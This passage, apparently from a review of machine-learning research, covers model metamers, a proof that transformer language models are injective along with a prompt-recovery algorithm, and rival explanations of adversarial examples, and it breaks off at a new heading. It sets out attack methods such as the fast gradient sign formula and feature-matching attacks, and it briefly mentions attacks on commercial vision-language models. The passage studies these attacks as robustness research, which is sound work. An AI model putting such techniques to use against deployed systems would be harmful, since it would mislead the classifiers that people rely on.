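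The match was never exact, so a metamer had to meet two conditions to be used. On three different measures, its activations had to match the original's more closely than the activations matched in any of a million random pairs of training examples. The network also had to give the metamer the same label as the original. The correlation between the metamer's activations and the original's was usually close to 1.

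In the vision experiments, people saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then chose one of 16 categories, such as dog, chair or airplane. They classified natural photographs correctly at least about 89% of the time. They also easily recognised metamers from the early stages, which looked much like the original photographs because those stages discard little. Recognition fell from stage to stage. For all ten standard networks in the main experiments, it was near the level of guessing at the last stages, where many of the metamers looked like noise. People's wrong answers showed no reliable pattern.

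Two networks that recognise spoken words gave similar results. People listened to two-second clips and typed the word in the middle, choosing from 793 words. Metamers from late stages sounded like noise, and few people could identify the word, although the networks still could.

Feather and colleagues then tested whether the way the networks were trained explained the problem. Networks trained without labels, by learning to treat different crops of one picture as alike, had the same problem. So did networks trained on pictures altered to make texture a poor guide to the object. Such training makes a network rely more on shape, but people found its metamers just as hard to recognise. It is therefore too simple to say that a late state represents texture rather than the object.

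Other networks couldn't recognise the late metamers either. Metamers that were hard for people were usually hard for other networks too, and the correlation was strong for both images and sounds. Each network seems to have its own set of inputs that it treats alike. Like the altered car, this is a problem for the view that a late state represents fur and floppy ears, since another network that responds to those features should detect them in the metamer. If the state represents some finer property, neither people nor other networks seem to use it.

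The result may instead show only how the network happened to extend its function beyond the training data. Metamers made from noise lie far from any photograph in that data, and as Feather and colleagues point out, many different functions fit the same training data. Whether the network's response to such inputs bears on the content of its states for ordinary photographs depends on which theory of content one accepts.

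The method also has limits as a comparison with people. The search may favour some parts of the pre-image over others. A network that merely copied its input would pass the test, since its only metamer would be the original. People may have peculiar pre-images too, but nobody can examine them in the same way because nobody can read the states of a whole brain or compute gradients for them. Feather and colleagues think such pre-images are unlikely to explain the gap, because some changes to the networks made it much smaller.

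### What makes metamers easier to recognise

The most effective change was adversarial training, in which the network learns from inputs altered by the worst small changes a search can find. It made metamers easier to recognise for every vision network Feather and colleagues tested it on. Training with random changes of the same size didn't have this effect. For the sound networks, training with adversarial changes to the raw sound wave helped in four of five cases, and training with adversarial changes at a later stage that imitates the inner ear helped more. But for every network, people still recognised late-stage metamers less well than natural images or sounds. The 16-way choice also makes the vision results look better than they are, since people can sometimes guess the category of a badly distorted picture.

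Across all the vision networks, resistance to small changes had a correlation of 0.73 with how recognisable a network's metamers were, but this came mostly from the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that resisted attacks about equally well. One smoothed its activations before discarding some of them, and the other began with a stage modelled on the visual cortex. People recognised the first network's metamers much better.

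Resistance to small changes and recognisable metamers are different properties. A classifier resists small changes if it gives the same label to pictures that look the same to people. Its metamers, which are pictures that produce the same internal state, are recognisable if people see them as the same kind of thing. A classifier can resist small changes and still have metamers that contain any amount of noise.

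Three studies from 2025 extend this work. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) looked for images that match a photograph's internal states in several networks at once, which should largely remove the effect of any one network's peculiarities. Late-stage metamers from a single network were still unrecognisable. Those from four convolutional networks (the family that includes AlexNet and ResNet) were recognisable and looked fairly natural. Combining ordinary vision transformers, which use a different architecture, brought no such improvement. Lukas and colleagues judged recognisability with other networks and image-quality measures, not with human participants, so their result supports the view that metamers are unrecognisable because of each network's peculiarities, but doesn't quite settle it.

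In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) searched for images as different as possible from a starting image while keeping the activation of a single output unit, such as the one for "cup", roughly constant. They measured the difference either in the pixels or at some layer. Maximising the difference in pixels mostly changed brightness and contrast, while maximising it in later layers changed texture and pose. People and other networks recognised the images from an adversarially trained ResNet50 better than those from an ordinary one, but this advantage shrank when the difference was measured in deep layers. These images are only loosely comparable to metamers, because the rest of the network's state was free to change and, in the pixel version, the unit's activation fell by about a third on average.

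The third study, *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), applies the method to networks that take graphs as input.

### Can two inputs share a state exactly?

Feather and colleagues' metamers match only approximately, as do feature adversaries, so neither shows whether different inputs ever share a complete internal state. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) claim that transformer language models are injective. Such a model reads a prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, computes an internal state for each, and predicts the next token from the last token's state. They claim that two different prompts almost surely produce different last states.

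The small layer from earlier shows why this is plausible. The inputs (3, 1, 2) and (4, 0, 3) shared a state because the weights had exactly the right values. If we change the top-left weight from 1 to 1.001, the first unit gives 4.003 for one input and 4.004 for the other, so the two inputs no longer share a state. Weights drawn at random almost never have exactly the right values.

Nikolaou and colleagues turn this into a proof. For two prompts s and s′, they take the squared distance between the last states as a function of the weights θ:

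h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The model's components are real-analytic, which is a strong form of smoothness. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that a random draw has no chance of landing on it. So if two prompts produce different states under even one setting of the weights, they produce different states under almost every setting, and such a setting can be constructed for any pair of prompts. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the result holds for all pairs at once. Training preserves this property because a step of gradient descent can't map a spread-out range of possible weights onto such a thin set.

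Collisions caused by ReLU, by contrast, can survive small changes to the weights. The inputs (−3, −1, −2) and (−5, 0, −2) both gave (0, 0), and they still do after any small change. This is why the proof requires smooth activation functions. According to Nikolaou and colleagues, all the activation functions in modern language models meet this condition. But many image classifiers use ReLU and max pooling, which are not smooth. Stored images are also finite in number, so a similar proof might work for smooth vision networks, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave vision transformers as an open problem.

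Their experiments agree with the theory. Among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, they found no two states at the last position closer than 0.000001, their threshold for a collision. The smallest distance in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 at the first layer and 0.62 at the last layer. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states and added every possible next token to each, which gave over 343 billion pairs per model, and again found no collisions. They also wrote an algorithm that recovers a prompt by trying tokens one at a time until the state matches. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small without error, but it needed the states at every position, not only the last.

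von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, accepts the result and examines its limits. The proof treats weights and activations as real numbers with unlimited precision. It doesn't cover several common training practices, such as clipping large gradients or updating weights at low precision. When von Strauss rounded activations to 8 bits, he still found no collisions in Llama-3 and Qwen models, but rounding to 4 bits produced a small number of them, mostly in deep layers. Nikolaou and colleagues had found no collisions at 4 bits, but they rounded the weights. Rounding the weights changes the calculation, while rounding the activations reduces the number of states available.

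Limited numerical precision forces some different inputs to produce exactly the same internal state. The last state in Llama-3.1-8B is a list of 4,096 numbers, which at 16 bits each can take at most 2^65,536 values. The model has about 128,000 possible tokens, so there are roughly 2^68,000 prompts of 4,000 tokens, and some of them must share a state. Nearly all of those prompts are gibberish, so the collisions needn't involve anything a person would write. The gap is much larger for InceptionV1, which has 2^1,204,224 possible input images at 8 bits per colour value, but at most 2^32,768 states for 1,024 late activations at 32 bits each. In image classifiers as people run them, some images must therefore share a state exactly, though counting doesn't identify which ones.

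### Why near-sharing can be enough

Jacobsen and colleagues' invertible network is injective by design, so every image has its own complete state. Yet pictures of entirely different things get exactly the same logits, so injectivity doesn't prevent the kind of confusion that makes shared states interesting. It means that the difference between two inputs is still present somewhere in the state, but later layers may make little or no use of it. Nikolaou and colleagues write that when someone fails to read information from a state, it isn't because the information is missing. That is right under their assumptions, but the presence of information is weak evidence that the model uses it.

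*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how the proof extends to a language model's output, so that two prompts almost surely give different probabilities for the next token. These differences can be too small to matter in practice. Suppose the distance between two sets of logits is at most twice the distance between the states they come from. If two states are 0.01 apart, each logit differs by at most 0.02, so a label that leads by more than 0.04 for one input also leads for the other. A feature adversary can therefore get the guide's label without matching the guide's state exactly.

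Whether a small difference between two states matters depends on the scale of the layer's values and on what later layers do with the difference. The threshold of 0.000001 was meant to detect exact collisions, so it can't be used to judge this. von Strauss divided the distance between two states by the number of tokens in which the prompts differ, and found that for the hardest pairs this ratio shrinks as prompts get longer. Nikolaou and colleagues found that in GPT-2 the smallest distance between states levels off as prompts get longer. The two findings are compatible because dividing a constant distance by more differing tokens gives a smaller ratio.

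Near-sharing complicates the argument from shared states. Exact sharing sorts all inputs into separate groups, because if x has the same state as x′, and x′ has the same state as x″, then x has the same state as x″. Near-sharing gives no such groups, because a chain of small steps can lead from the state for a dog image to the state for a car image. Kamberov makes a similar point about people, who may be unable to tell a from b or b from c but can easily tell a from c. An argument from near-sharing therefore needs a reason for choosing a particular distance as the cutoff, and the most natural one is that later layers treat states within that distance alike.

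Brains may also put two images in the same category without representing them with exactly the same internal state. Feather and colleagues suggest that a sensory system might represent an object's identity and its pose along separate directions of the same state. Two views of a dog would then produce different states, but a later stage that reads only the identity direction would treat them as the same.

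## Why do classifiers have adversarial examples?

Researchers first suspected that adversarial examples arose because deep networks were too irregular, with wrong answers scattered in tiny pockets among the right ones. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues argued almost the opposite, that networks behave too much like simple weighted sums. Some later researchers proposed that the cause was faint patterns in the photographs that actually predict the label, and others that it was the way a network stores more features than it has dimensions.

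### Small changes that add up

Suppose a classifier computes its score for "dog" as a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. To raise the score, we add 0.01 to each pixel with a positive weight and subtract 0.01 from each pixel with a negative weight. Each change adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the score, so together they add 1.0. If we instead add or subtract 0.01 at random for each pixel, most of the changes cancel. The score then typically moves by 0.0001 × √10,000 = 0.01, a hundred times less.

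Suppose a linear classifier takes an image of n pixels, its weights have average size m, and each pixel can change by at most ε. The worst change shifts the score by εmn, while a random change shifts it by about εm√n. If m and ε stay fixed, the worst shift grows in proportion to the number of pixels, so in a large image, a change too small to see can have a big effect on the score.

A deep network isn't a weighted sum. But Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it is close to one over short distances, because designers choose components such as ReLU that make training easy. If so, a single gradient calculation should be enough to fool it:

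η = ε · sign(∇_x J)

Here J is the classifier's error on the image x, and η is the change to the image. Each pixel's value changes by ε in whichever direction increases the error. Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method.

They tested it on handwritten digits, using brightness changes of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which are visible but don't stop people reading the digits. A linear classifier that told 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on the original digits and 99% on the altered ones, so adversarial examples don't require a deep network. A deep network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits. Training it on digits with random noise of the same size still left an error rate of 86% to 90%, as expected if random changes mostly cancel out.

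*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the basic assumption behind the linear explanation. A network built from ReLUs divides the space of possible images into regions and is exactly linear within each one. On a strict reading of the linear explanation, a photograph and its altered version should lie in the same region, but they lay in different regions. A line in the direction of the attack also crossed more region boundaries than a line in a random direction. The paper concludes that these results falsify the assumption.

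That rules out the strict version. But a network's slope may change only a little at each boundary, and one-step attacks work often enough that the gradient must remain a usable guide for some distance. So near-linearity still seems a good explanation of how tiny changes can change a label, although Sabour and colleagues' test suggests it doesn't explain feature adversaries.

It also doesn't explain why the weights have the values they do. The pattern of 0.01s and −0.01s in the example might be an accident of training or might match a real difference between photographs of dogs and other photographs.

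### Faint patterns that predict the label

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the difference is often real. They define a feature as a function f that assigns a number to every image, such as how furry it is, scaled so that the average is 0 and the variance is 1. The label y is either +1 or −1. They then distinguish features as follows:

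- A feature is ρ-useful if E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above 0.
- A useful feature is γ-robustly useful if E[inf_{δ∈Δ(x)} y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ above 0.
- A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above 0, but isn't γ-robustly useful for any γ of 0 or more.

E is the average over ordinary labelled images, Δ(x) is the set of changes an attacker may make to x, and inf is the lowest value those changes can produce. So a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and also robust if it still does so after the worst allowed change.

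The 10,000-pixel score can be a useful, non-robust feature. Suppose dog photographs average 0.005 brighter than the overall mean at every pixel with a positive weight and 0.005 darker at every pixel with a negative weight, and cat photographs differ in the opposite way. The score averages 0.5 for dogs and −0.5 for cats. If each pixel also varies independently by about 0.1, the score varies by only 0.01 × 0.1 × √10,000 = 0.1, so its sign almost always identifies the animal. But the attack shifts the score by 1.0, which turns a typical dog's 0.5 into −0.5. After the feature is scaled to a variance of 1, its usefulness is about 0.98, which falls to about −0.98 under the worst-case attack.

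The linear explanation and the non-robust features explanation are both true in this example. Small changes add up because the classifier is linear, and training produced those weights because of the faint difference between dogs and cats. As in the argument about cross-entropy, ordinary training rewards a classifier for using any feature that lowers its error, whether or not people can see it.

Ilyas and colleagues also worked out a simple case mathematically, in which each class is a Gaussian cloud of points. Suppose we classify animals by two measurements. For dogs, the first averages 1 and typically varies by 1, and the second averages 0.1 and varies by 0.1. For cats, the averages are −1 and −0.1. The measurements are equally informative, but the best classifier weights each one by its average for dogs divided by its variance, so the weights are 1 and 10. A typical dog scores 1 × 1 +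 10 × 0.1 = 2, and lowering the second measurement by just 0.2 reduces that score to 0.

Under adversarial training, the classifier behaves as if the measurements varied more than they do. In a slightly simplified version of the problem, Ilyas and colleagues prove that it replaces each variance σ² with

σ²/2 + 1/λ + √(σ²/λ + σ⁴/4)

where a smaller λ corresponds to a stronger attack. With λ = 10, the first weight falls from 1 to about 0.84, but the second falls from 10 to about 0.73. The classifier gives up much of the evidence in the second measurement, because a small change can reverse it.

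### Training on images that look mislabelled

To test whether real classifiers use such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on images whose labels all looked wrong. For each training image, they chose a target label different from the true one, altered the image slightly until a standard classifier gave it the target label, and stored the altered image with that label. A picture that still looked like a deer might now be labeled "dog". They then trained a new network from scratch on these images and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

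They chose the targets in two ways. With random targets, a deer's label was unrelated to how the animal looked. With fixed targets, they relabelled each class as the next one in the list, so every deer was labelled "dog". The fixed version is a harder test, because a network that learned to recognise deer by their visible shape would call every ordinary deer a dog. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and from Restricted ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

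| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, and a network that relied on visible shape in the fixed version would score lower. The new network must therefore have learned something from the small changes that also helps it classify ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that the attack had added non-robust features of the target class.

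Their other experiment tried to remove the non-robust features. For each training image, they took an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until both images produced nearly the same late-layer activations in an adversarially trained network. They gave the adjusted image the training image's label. A new network, trained on these adjusted images without adversarial training, classified normal photographs well and also resisted small adversarial changes. When they used a standard network for the matching instead, the adjusted images mostly still looked like the unrelated images they started from. A network trained on them classified normal photographs accurately but had almost no resistance to attack.

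The images made with the standard network are much like feature adversaries. A new network can learn from them, which suggests that the altered car in Sabour and colleagues' experiment may contain a faint pattern that actually occurs with dogs in photographs. Defenders of the feature view have to claim that it does.

The claim that the first set of images contains only robust features has held up less well. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with an attack that could change each colour value by up to 8 of 255 steps. Under this attack, classifiers given ordinary training on the supposedly robust images were only 2.0% accurate, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They found that the images still contained non-robust features.

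### Bugs, leaks and copied mistakes

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published a set of replies to Ilyas and colleagues. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attacker can also make adversarial examples with no useful features in them. Besides the network under attack, he trained ten more with the same design but different random starting weights. He then searched for a change that lowered this sum:

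L(f, x, target) + average over i of L(f_i, x, true label)

L is the error, f is the network under attack and the f_i are the other ten. A change that added a real trace of a dog would push all eleven networks towards "dog", so the second term penalises it. The search therefore favours changes that exploit peculiarities of f.

Nakkiran's images fooled the attacked network 98.6% of the time, but they made a newly trained network give the target label only 0.8% of the time. An ordinary attack with the same cap on the change to each pixel did so 52.1% of the time. He then repeated the training experiment with fixed targets on CIFAR-10. The table shows how often the new network gave an ordinary image its true label, and how often it gave the label after the true one in the list, as it would if it had learned from the visible shapes.

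| Attack used to make the training images | True label | Next label in the list |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, cap on each pixel | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, cap on each pixel | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, cap on total distance | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, cap on total distance | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The new network learned almost nothing about the true classes from his images. The results for ordinary attacks are also weaker than those of Ilyas and colleagues. When the change to each pixel was capped, the new network relied more on the misleading shapes than on the added features. How heavily a network relies on non-robust features evidently depends on the details of the attack.

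Nakkiran also built a problem in which he saw no non-robust features. The images were all black or all white, with a little noise in the pixels, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple linear rule could resist changes of up to 0.9, but a deep network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels gave different answers for almost all test images after a change of only 0.01. The network was robust if training stopped after one pass through the images, so the weakness came from overfitting.

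Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted these results in their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*. They had meant to claim only that many adversarial examples, not all, come from useful features, so fixing the bugs in a network won't remove every adversarial example.

The distinction affects what we can infer from a shared state. If the search that altered the car exploited a peculiarity of one network's weights, it may not have added any of the faint traces of a dog that the feature view describes. The car and the dog would still have something in common, because both produce the state, but it wouldn't help to recognise dogs in other photographs.

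Gabriel Goh raised a different worry about the version with random targets. A robust feature can't change sign under a small attack, but it can move slightly, and that might be enough to learn from. Suppose a feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attack can move it by 0.1. With random labels, the feature starts out unrelated to the label. The attack then moves its value in every image 0.1 towards the target, which gives it a slight correlation with the label. With fixed targets, a cat labelled "dog" still has a value of at least 0.9, so the feature still indicates a cat.

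Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this on CIFAR-10 by training a linear classifier on ten features he could prove were robust. It reached 23.5% accuracy with random targets but only 6.81%, below chance, with fixed targets. (The corresponding CIFAR-10 figure to compare with the 23.5% is 63.3%, not the 88% Goh uses, which is for Restricted ImageNet.) Part of the random-target result may therefore come from robust features. The leak may be larger than Goh measured, because he used only linear features, but it doesn't explain the fixed-target result.

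Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argued that the new network copied the old one by learning from its mistakes. He briefly trained a network on CIFAR-10, then collected the 18,768 training images it misclassified and kept its incorrect labels. A new network trained only on these unaltered, mislabelled images reached 49.7% accuracy on the normal test set. Another network, trained on pictures of clothing that a digit classifier had labelled as digits, learned to read handwritten digits with 91% accuracy.

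Wallace's results show that this kind of learning doesn't require altering the images. But the new network can copy something that works on ordinary images only if the old network already had it. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that a mediocre network may have called a horse on grass a "frog" because it associates green with frogs, and a new network could learn the same association. They also point out that training on Nakkiran's images fails, even though those images carry one network's mistakes too. Copying mistakes is therefore not enough, and it matters which features led to them.

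None of these experiments fixes a weakness in the formal definition of non-robust features. Nakkiran calls the definition vacuous because every set of images has features that meet it. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) shows how this can happen. If we add a useless but fragile pattern to a robust feature such as fur, the fur makes the sum useful and the pattern makes it non-robust. Ilyas and colleagues agree but reply that such a mixture couldn't explain their results, because the attack would reverse only the useless part, and a network trained with fixed targets would learn to associate the fur with the wrong label.

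Li, Wang and colleagues later disputed whether non-robust features are useful in a broader sense, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023). They extracted robust and non-robust features from classifiers trained with labels, trained other networks on these features, and compared the results with training on the full images. They used several training methods, including contrastive learning, which teaches a network to treat different crops of one picture as alike, and diffusion training, which teaches it to remove noise. The table gives accuracy as a share of what the same method achieved with full Tiny-ImageNet images.

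| Features | Training with labels | Contrastive learning | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 0.880 | 0.775 | 0.861 |
| Non-robust | 0.645 | 0.074 | 0.141 |

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work only for one way of training. They compare them to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern that an attacker plants in the training images. The comparison goes too far, because non-robust features, unlike a planted pattern, help predict the labels of ordinary photographs. Training without labels does little to preserve a faint pattern when the visible content is so much stronger, so the failure of these methods to pick up non-robust features doesn't show that the features are absent. But the result is evidence against the idea that any good vision system would detect them.

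Two papers from 2026 suggest that these features matter outside attack experiments. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the idea to medical images. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images on which adversarially trained networks do better than ordinary ones, and argues that non-robust features misled the ordinary networks. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses whether such patterns are real properties of the objects pictured or artefacts.

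### Features that share directions

The explanation from non-robust features describes patterns in the images but not how a network stores them. Elhage and colleagues suggested that this storage may be partly why classifiers have adversarial examples. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions can't all be at right angles, so activating one feature slightly affects the readings of others. Superposition works well as long as features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most images.

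Take a layer with two units that stores three features along directions of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart:

- fur: (1, 0)
- floppy ears: (−1/2, √3/2)
- wheels: (−1/2, −√3/2)

To read a feature, a later layer multiplies each number in the state by the matching number in that feature's direction, adds the products, and sets the total to zero if it is negative. A picture with only fur at strength 1 produces the state (1, 0). The total for fur is 1, and the totals for ears and wheels are both −1/2, which the layer sets to 0. Two units can therefore represent three features without error if only one is present at a time.

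But the three directions add up to (0, 0), so a picture with fur, floppy ears and wheels, all at strength 1, produces the same state as a picture with none of them. Adding the same amount of all three leaves any state unchanged, so fur at 2 with ears and wheels at 1 gives (1, 0), the same state as fur alone at 1. If photographs rarely contain all three, this overlap causes few errors during training, so training does little to prevent it.

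In this example, the state occurs when fur, ears and wheels are all present, though it normally occurs when all three are absent. If the state is about those features, as the feature view holds, it is false. Saying that it represents features rather than dogs therefore doesn't remove the misrepresentation here, although it does for the plush slipper.

In a larger layer, an attacker can use the overlaps to create a false reading. Suppose each of fifty features overlaps with the target by 0.2. Fully activating one of them adds 0.2 to the target's reading, which the network can cancel by learning an offset of −0.2. But if an attacker activates all fifty at a strength of 0.1, they add 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.0, and the offset still leaves a reading of 0.8. As in the linear explanation, many small effects add up, but here they come from small amounts of many features instead of small changes to many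 pixels.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this idea first on toy networks. Each network took 100 features as input, compressed them into 20 hidden units and tried to reconstruct them. They trained 30 of these networks on data that ranged from every feature always being present to each being present 10% of the time. With sparser data, a network stores more features per unit. For each network, they searched for the input change that most damaged the reconstruction, limiting its size to 10% of the input's average length.

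Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable, with a correlation of about 0.99 under the attack that Elhage and colleagues had used. Vulnerability dipped at one point, where the networks stored features in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. Adversarial training also reduced superposition at a given level of sparsity, and made the overlaps between features about half as large as in ordinary networks. But the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the overlaps seems to matter as well as the total.

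Their evidence from a real classifier is less direct. Nobody can list all the features that ResNet18 stores, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rebuild a layer's state from a few directions chosen from a long list. They assumed that more superposition makes this harder. The autoencoders rebuilt the states of adversarially trained ResNet18s more accurately, and accuracy rose with the strength of the training. Gorton and Lewis also found that ordinary images activated an average of 126 autoencoder features at ResNet18's last stage, while images from a strong, many-step attack activated 351. This is consistent with attacks working by activating many overlapping features. However, the one-step fast gradient sign attack raised the number at that stage only to 128. Gorton and Lewis suggest that only many-step attacks fully exploit the overlaps in later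 layers.

In the toy experiments, changing superposition changed robustness and changing robustness changed superposition, which supports causation in both directions. For ResNet18, Gorton and Lewis could only change robustness, because they had no way to set the amount of superposition in a real network. They conclude that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples and may be the main one. The first claim is well supported for the toy networks, but the second is still a conjecture.

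In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tried to connect this work with that of Ilyas and colleagues. He proposed that adversarial training reduces superposition because it makes a network discard its non-robust features, leaving fewer to store. He tested this on the same kind of toy network, but decided in advance which of the 100 features counted as robust. He multiplied the 30 robust features by 6 and the 70 non-robust ones by 0.2. At each of four levels of sparsity, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features. At the two sparsest levels, the network with ordinary training kept all 100.

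The experiment's design makes this striking match almost inevitable. Elimadi set the size of the attack at 10% of the average input length, or roughly 1 for this data. An active robust feature had a strength of about 5, but no non-robust feature could be stronger than 0.2, so the attack could swamp any non-robust feature. His networks also reconstruct their input rather than predict labels, so his non-robust features are faint but not useful in Ilyas and colleagues' sense. Elimadi acknowledges that his features are only an approximation and that the idea needs testing on real models. Still, the experiment shows that adversarial training can reduce superposition by discarding faint features.

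### Transfer between models

An adversarial example made for one network often fools another with different training images or a different design. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny, scattered pockets, since two networks would be unlikely to have the same pockets. In their account, networks trained on the same task learn similar weights, so a change that aligns with one network's weights also aligns with the other's.

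They tested this on digits altered to fool a deep network. When a linear classifier also got such a digit wrong, it gave the same wrong label as the deep network 84.6% of the time. When a much less linear network, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored pattern, got one wrong, it gave the deep network's label 54.3% of the time. The difference fits the linear explanation. But Ilyas and colleagues would also expect the classifiers to agree, because all three learned from the same digits and could have picked up the same useful patterns.

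If adversarial examples transfer between networks because the networks share useful features, images that transfer well should also be good training data. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-target images they had made with a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from those images were also the ones that the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often. Nakkiran's images fit the same pattern, since they don't transfer and other networks don't learn from them. The linear explanation is consistent with these results but doesn't predict them.

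Crawford and colleagues used transfer to measure how much an attack relies on useful features. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different starting weights, measured how far the attack moved the copies' average probabilities, and divided this by the typical distance between ordinary images of the two classes. A result near 1 means the copies treat the altered image as if it belonged to another class, and a result near 0 means the attack exploited a bug in one network. By this measure, weak attacks often relied on bugs, while stronger ones mostly used features.

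A measure based on transfer can't also show that transfer comes from features, so Crawford and colleagues looked for other signs. They altered adversarial images with the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts used in the network's training. Images from an ordinary attack kept the target label 95.1% of the time, while images made by Nakkiran's method went back to their original label 85.7% of the time. This suggests that the bugs Nakkiran's method produces depend on the exact pixels, while the features an ordinary attack adds survive small changes of view, as expected of something that helps classify ordinary photographs.

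Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples hardly transfer between networks trained in different ways, which makes sense if those networks use different faint features. In his search, Nakkiran penalised whatever the networks had in common. The attacks on commercial vision-language models that match several encoders at once favour shared features instead, which is consistent with their better transfer.

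If superposition causes adversarial examples, an attack should transfer from one network to another only if both store features with similar overlaps. Recognising the same features isn't enough, because the networks could arrange them differently. Gorton and Lewis think superposition can explain transfer, but they ran no experiment on it. In their toy networks, ordinary and adversarially trained versions arranged features in strikingly similar ways when the data had the same sparsity. That gives some reason to expect separate networks to develop similar overlaps, but a direct test would compare the overlaps in two real networks with how often attacks transfer between them.

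Near-linearity, non-robust features, bugs and superposition can all contribute to the same adversarial example. A small change to an image might activate faint but useful features and interfere with others through overlapping directions, and its effects might add up across thousands of pixels because the network is nearly linear. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) is harder to fit with these explanations. It attributes adversarial examples to the very high dimension of the set of inputs that a network assigns to a concept. The paper argues against the non-robust features account because robust networks shrink this whole set rather than just ignoring particular features. But a network that discarded most of its features, as Elimadi's did, might shrink the set too. The paper also rejects the idea that networks fail only on images unlike any natural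 photograph, citing earlier work by Stutz and colleagues that also found adversarial examples among natural-looking images.

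## Can a classifier's decisions be explained by its features?

To explain why a classifier labelled a particular photograph "Labrador retriever", researchers need more than a general explanation of why classifiers have adversarial examples. They trace the decision to features, for example by claiming that the classifier responded to a snout and a floppy ear. A good test of such an explanation is whether it predicts mistakes. If a snout raises the score for "Labrador retriever", pasting a snout into a different picture should raise that score too.

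### How researchers make the explanations

An attribution map shows which pixels mattered to a decision. The simplest kind, a saliency map, takes the gradient of a label's logit z_c with respect to the image and records its size at each pixel:

M_i = |∂z_c / ∂x_i|

Suppose a tiny classifier computes its "dog" logit as 3x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 2x₃, where each x is a pixel value. Its saliency map, which shows the size of the gradient at each pixel, is (3, 0.5, 2), so the first pixel is brightest. The map shows where a small change would affect the logit most, which isn't always where the evidence is. If x₁ is 0, the first pixel adds nothing to the logit but is still the brightest point on the map. The fast gradient sign method uses almost the same gradient but keeps only the sign at each pixel.

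Feature visualisation looks for an input that excites a chosen unit as much as possible. Starting from noise, a search adjusts the pixels to

maximise a_j(x) − R(x)

where a_j(x) is the unit's activation and R(x) is a penalty for looking unnatural. Without the penalty, the result usually looks like noise to people. The penalty makes the picture readable, but it also means that the researcher has partly decided what the picture will look like. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, describe one of the clearest results, a unit that responds to golf balls, tennis balls, footballs and baseballs. They consider such clear units the exception.

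A sparse autoencoder, the tool that Gorton and Lewis used on ResNet18, rebuilds an internal state from a few learned directions. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, write the two steps as

z = φ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here h is the internal state, z is the list of feature strengths, and ĥ is the rebuilt state. The function φ sets most of the strengths to zero, for example by keeping only the k largest. Training makes ĥ as close to h as possible. Researchers then name each entry of z after the inputs that activate it most.

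In the two-unit layer that stored fur, floppy ears and wheels, a picture with only fur and a picture with all three features both produced the state (1, 0). An autoencoder that has learned the layer's three directions encodes that state as z = (1, 0, 0), so it detects only fur in both pictures.

An explanation computed from a layer's state alone cannot distinguish between two images that produce the same state. If a car photograph is altered until its state at a late layer exactly matches a dog photograph's, an autoencoder at that layer will list the dog's features for the car. The list may correctly explain why the classifier answered "dog", but it describes the photograph poorly. A saliency map can still differ between the two images, because it also depends on the earlier layers.

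### Explanations that predicted mistakes

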